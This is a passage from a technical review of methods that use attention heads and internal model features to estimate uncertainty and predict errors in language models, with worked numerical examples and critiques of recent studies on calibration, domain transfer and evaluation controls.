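RAUQ and TOHA work using only a few heads, which suggests that the signal is concentrated. But van Dijk's probe performed no worse without the 50 heads that had the largest weights, and Role-Break finds most of the change outside the top 10% of heads. These results are compatible if many heads carry overlapping information.

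Suppose each of 1,000 heads gives a noisy reading that is one standard deviation higher on wrong answers than on right ones, and the errors of any two heads have a correlation of 0.5. If the readings are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.76 for a single head, 0.83 for the average of ten heads, and 0.84 for the average of all 1,000. Ten heads do nearly as well as the full set, and removing any 50 heads from the full set makes no noticeable difference to its AUROC, so finding a few heads that work does not show that the others lack the signal.

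Now suppose that half the heads give lower readings on wrong answers instead of higher ones. The plain average of all 1,000 then shows no difference between right and wrong answers. A method that accounts for each head's direction can restore the difference by reversing the readings of those heads before averaging. A pooled score can therefore fail even when every head carries a signal.

The studies also measured different things. RAUQ uses one weight per token and combines it with probabilities. TOHA measures links to a supplied text, which suits heads that copy. Role-Break measures attention to whole sources in models that process images. The studies' error labels differ too, and include automatically scored agreement with a reference answer, unsupported statements, and mentions of objects that are not in a photograph. A head that responds to one kind of error may not respond to another.

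Supervision affects how many heads appear useful. A probe with thousands of labelled examples can learn a small weight for each head, while a method with few or no labels needs a simple rule for choosing heads. The learned weights often fail on new tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Lookback Lens, a classifier that compares each head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer. Its average rejection ratio was 0.519 when trained on the target task and 0.114 when trained on the other tasks. RAUQ, which learns no such weights, scored 0.420 on the same datasets. A simple rule can therefore work better on unfamiliar data, even if it ignores most of the signal.

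None of these studies compared its detector with between-head divergence on the same answers. They show that averaging the heads' values can discard information about errors, but divergence might preserve some of that information. To find out, researchers could train one probe on each head's separate values and another on only the divergence in each layer, then test both on new tasks with answers of similar length.

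## Is predicting errors the same as measuring uncertainty?

Researchers judge most head-based scores by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A score can do this without reflecting the model's confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions with 90% accuracy and 100 medical questions with 50% accuracy. A score of 0 for every geography question and 1 for every medical question detects errors with an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as HeadEntropy's average without training. Yet this score depends only on the topic and uses no information from inside the model.

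Question difficulty, answer length and missing context can work in the same way. If someone removes the passage a question depends on, retrieval heads have nothing to retrieve, and the answer will often be wrong even if the model gives it a high probability.

How well an uncertainty score predicts errors also depends on what counts as an error. In RAGTruth, which Agnimo and colleagues used to test uncertainty scores, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it. A model that learned the fact in training may be justifiably certain of it.

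### Confident or unsure, right or wrong

Take 100 invented answers, and suppose that the model is either confident or unsure about each one.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60 | 10 |
| Unsure | 15 | 15 |

A score that perfectly identifies the unsure answers detects errors with an AUROC of only 0.70, because the model is confident in 10 of its errors and unsure of 15 of its correct answers. Any score with a higher AUROC on these answers must contain information beyond whether the model is confident, so it can detect errors better even if it measures uncertainty less accurately.

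Two comparisons separate uncertainty from error. One is between confident and unsure answers that are all correct, and the other is between correct and wrong answers that the model is equally confident in.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, made both comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. They measured the entropy over the four answer letters, counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as unsure, and left out the middle half. They studied features of the residual stream rather than individual heads, using sparse autoencoders to extract the features at each layer and then testing which were more active in one group than in another.

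They call a feature an uncertainty feature if it was significantly more active only on unsure right answers, an incorrectness feature if only on confident wrong answers, and "confounded" if on both. The last column of the table gives the share of features that kept their label when the researchers instead split all questions at the median entropy.

| Feature type | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Kept their label (Llama, Gemma) |
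|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7%, 61.1% |
| Incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5%, 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | 90.2%, 63.1% |

Patel and colleagues set the features to zero at the last token of the prompt to find out what they do. Removing a single uncertainty feature in a late layer lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points and Gemma's by up to 8.7. Their description of these features as functionally essential fits only some of them. In Llama, 63 of the 160 features they tested could be removed without harm, and removing those 63 together lowered the entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy.

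Removing incorrectness features made almost no difference to accuracy. Of the 137 features tested in Llama, 68% had a near-zero effect, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. For the 195 features tested in Gemma, the average change was −0.01 percentage points. The features seem to accompany errors without causing them.

However, the evidence for a separate group of incorrectness features is weak. Few of them kept their label under the median split, and most of the others were relabeled as confounded. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features at a significance level of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features with no real link to errors, at least 250 would pass by chance, nearly as many as the 255 they found in Llama. That would also explain why removing the incorrectness features had so little effect.

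The confounded features give the clearest evidence that a model's confidence can change substantially with little change in its accuracy. The researchers selected 55 of them in Llama whose removal had lowered entropy without harming accuracy, then tested the model with all 55 removed on a separate set of about 7,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, while average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. Removing random features that they had selected in the same way barely changed either number. In Gemma, removing 39 confounded features raised accuracy by 0.2 points and cut entropy from 0.529 to 0.278.

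The model's confidence therefore rose far more than its accuracy. If the most probable answer has a probability of $p$, the entropy is at least $-\log p$. An average entropy of 0.205 then implies an average confidence of at least

$$e^{-0.205} = 0.81$$

With an accuracy of 0.63, the expected calibration error must be at least 0.18. The removal left Llama clearly overconfident, though Patel and colleagues present it as an improvement. When they instead selected features only by whether removing them lowered entropy, entropy fell by almost the same amount and accuracy dropped by 10.8 points.

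Confounded features were also the best at predicting errors. A classifier using just three of them from one middle layer of Llama had an AUROC of 0.787. When the model answered only questions that the classifier gave at least a 60% chance of success, it answered 53% of all questions and got 81% of those right. The entropy of the output alone did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, so the main advantage of the three features is that they can be used to estimate reliability before the model finishes its computation.

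### Two signals in self-prediction

A probe trained to predict errors could learn how concentrated the model's answer probabilities are or which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found both signals when they trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering.

The questions were multiple-choice and covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is predictive entropy, reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For $M$ options,

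$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

A model that gives a probability of 0.95 to a wrong option and splits the rest equally among the other three has an accuracy of 0.017 on that question and a consistency of 0.82. A predictor that relied on consistency would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on that question.

Before training, the models' stated estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual accuracy. Yax and colleagues then trained small add-on weights in each model along with a linear probe on its final layer, and the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics that they had kept out of training. (Part of the gain may come from replacing stated numbers with a probe.)

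On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained estimate correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimate greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong option, and it never fell below the chance level of 25%, although the true accuracy often did. On arithmetic, the estimate correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. No category appeared in both the training and test sets, but the test category was similar in kind and difficulty to several training categories. Models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency everywhere. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data,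 the closer the estimate tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy.

Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. Accuracy tracking reflects the model's past performance more than its present uncertainty. Consistency tracking developed earlier in training and also worked with a probe halfway through the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and fairly small models with compressed weights.

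This is a problem for head-based probes because the signal that transfers to new topics is already in the output probabilities, and any signal that could reveal confident errors may work only on data similar to the training data. The trained version of HeadEntropy fits this pattern, losing almost all its advantage on unfamiliar datasets.

### Does looking deeper help?

Liang and colleagues compare four points where researchers can observe uncertainty. From the inside out, they are the updates that heads and feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, the hidden state (the residual stream itself), the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. The updates determine the hidden state, which determines the probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is. Each step discards information, so an outer point cannot contain more information about correctness than an inner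 one.

To see how much of that information a probe can use, they tested three models on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. They first gave a probe only features of the meanings, based on the model's main answer and 20 sampled answers. They then added features of the token probabilities, then the hidden state at the end of the answer, and finally component features, including attention entropy, the share of attention on the prompt, and the size of each layer's update. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the models, including the trivia results for Qwen mentioned earlier.

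| Features available to the probe | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| + components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

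The component features raised the AUROC only slightly, by about 0.002 on average across all nine combinations of model and dataset, with changes ranging from −0.005 to +0.009. These results don't rule out a stronger signal in individual heads, because Liang and colleagues pooled the heads before training the probe.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hidden state helped most with confident errors. This seems to conflict with Yax and colleagues' suggestion that a model may be unable to detect such errors internally. But Liang and colleagues report results only within each dataset, so their probes could have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Testing the probes on a different dataset would show how much of the gain transfers.

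Even if the components contain more information, a simple summary of them, such as their variance, may contain none of it. Suppose one of four heads retrieves a fact from memory and another copies from an unreliable passage. On one question, only the memory head contributes to the logit gap in favour of the chosen answer, adding 4. On another, only the copying head contributes, also adding 4. The variance across heads is the same on both questions, even though the second answer comes from an unreliable passage.

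| Source of the answer | Contributions of the four heads | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Unreliable passage | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |

If memory is usually right here and the passage is usually wrong, a probe that receives all four contributions can predict the errors. The variance can't predict them because it ignores which head made which contribution, so it is the same in both rows. The sum is also the same in both rows, and therefore so is the model's confidence.

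Existing scores lose information in a similar way. Liang and colleagues compared one established score at each observation point with a probe at the same point, and no score outperformed its probe. A simplified RAUQ, which uses one head per layer, fell furthest short. A score based on the spread of hidden states across sampled answers performed at chance on MMLU because the samples had nearly identical hidden states.

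### What a head-based score should add

A head-based score first has to improve on the output probabilities. The direct test is to compare two error predictors on new questions, one using answer probability and predictive entropy and the other using those plus the head-based score. A high AUROC for the score alone is not enough. Liang and colleagues found that a part of the hidden state with little effect on the output predicted correctness well by itself, but added almost nothing when the probe also had the rest of the hidden state.

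A score that adds nothing to existing methods could still be worth using if it saves computation, for example if it matches a method that needs 20 sampled answers but needs only one itself. The comparison should then include ordinary predictive entropy, which also takes little computation.

If the score improves a predictor that already includes output uncertainty, the improvement must come from something else. To show that a score measures uncertainty, researchers would need to check whether it rises with predictive entropy among right answers and, separately, among wrong ones. The image-caption study of between-head divergence made a similar comparison by analyzing real and hallucinated objects separately. Researchers would need to check whether a score distinguishes right from wrong answers with similar confidence to show that it detects errors beyond what uncertainty predicts.

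### Controls for length and token type

The earlier result for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, where token count alone outperformed every uncertainty score, shows why evaluations need to control for length. The best of those scores, the older attention score from *LLM-Check*, had an AUROC of 0.69. Agnimo and colleagues used a version that sums values over every token, including prompt tokens, and its correlation with token count across the study was 0.61.

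They then sorted the answers by length into five equal groups and repeated the test within each, which revealed differences that a single AUROC for all lengths would have hidden. Within the groups, token count had average AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance. The attention score for Llama-2-13B had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.77 and worked better on longer answers, so length does not fully explain the score's performance. The probability of the whole answer remained useful in all five groups for Mistral-7B, but was near or below chance for both Llama models.

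Scores for individual tokens also need a control for the type of token. Names and numbers are more likely than words such as "the" to contain factual errors, and some heads behave differently when the model generates them. A score could therefore appear to detect errors when it only detects names. Comparing wrong names with right names at similar positions in the answer would remove most of this effect.

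### Transfer to new domains

Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, and the ranking on one task hardly carried over to another. The tasks were faithfulness to a supplied text, short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist. For the same model on two different tasks, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau) averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This means any two scores keep their order only about 55% of the time. Agreement between models on the same task was higher, from 0.30 to 0.71.

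A head-based score therefore needs a test on a domain that wasn't used to design it. Researchers should choose the heads, their weights and the direction of the score before the test, since a high value can indicate an error in one model and a correct answer in another. The new domain also has to differ substantially from those used in the design. Yax and colleagues separated training from test questions by category, but the arithmetic categories were so similar that accuracy tracking looked like a general ability.

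AUROCs within each topic are also informative. In the geography and medicine example, the score that depends only on topic has an AUROC of 0.74 overall but 0.5 within each topic.

### Calibration as well as ranking

Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that evaluate uncertainty against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures such as AUROC. A good ranking is enough to send the riskiest answers to a human reviewer, but deciding whether an answer is safe to use requires an estimate of how often such answers are wrong.

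A between-head divergence of 0.8 does not by itself correspond to a particular probability of error. Researchers would have to use labelled answers to convert divergence into a probability of error, then check the conversion on new data. Suppose they fit the conversion on data where 20% of answers are wrong and apply it to data where 50% are wrong. If the divergence scores have the same distribution in both datasets, the predicted risk will still average 20%, so the calibration error will be at least 0.30, even if the scores rank answers by risk as well as before.

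Even a well-calibrated probability of error does not measure the model's confidence. In the earlier example, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.90 as the capital of Australia. A detector trained on the model's geography mistakes might put the chance of an error at 0.80. The detector would be useful because its estimate differs from the model's confidence.
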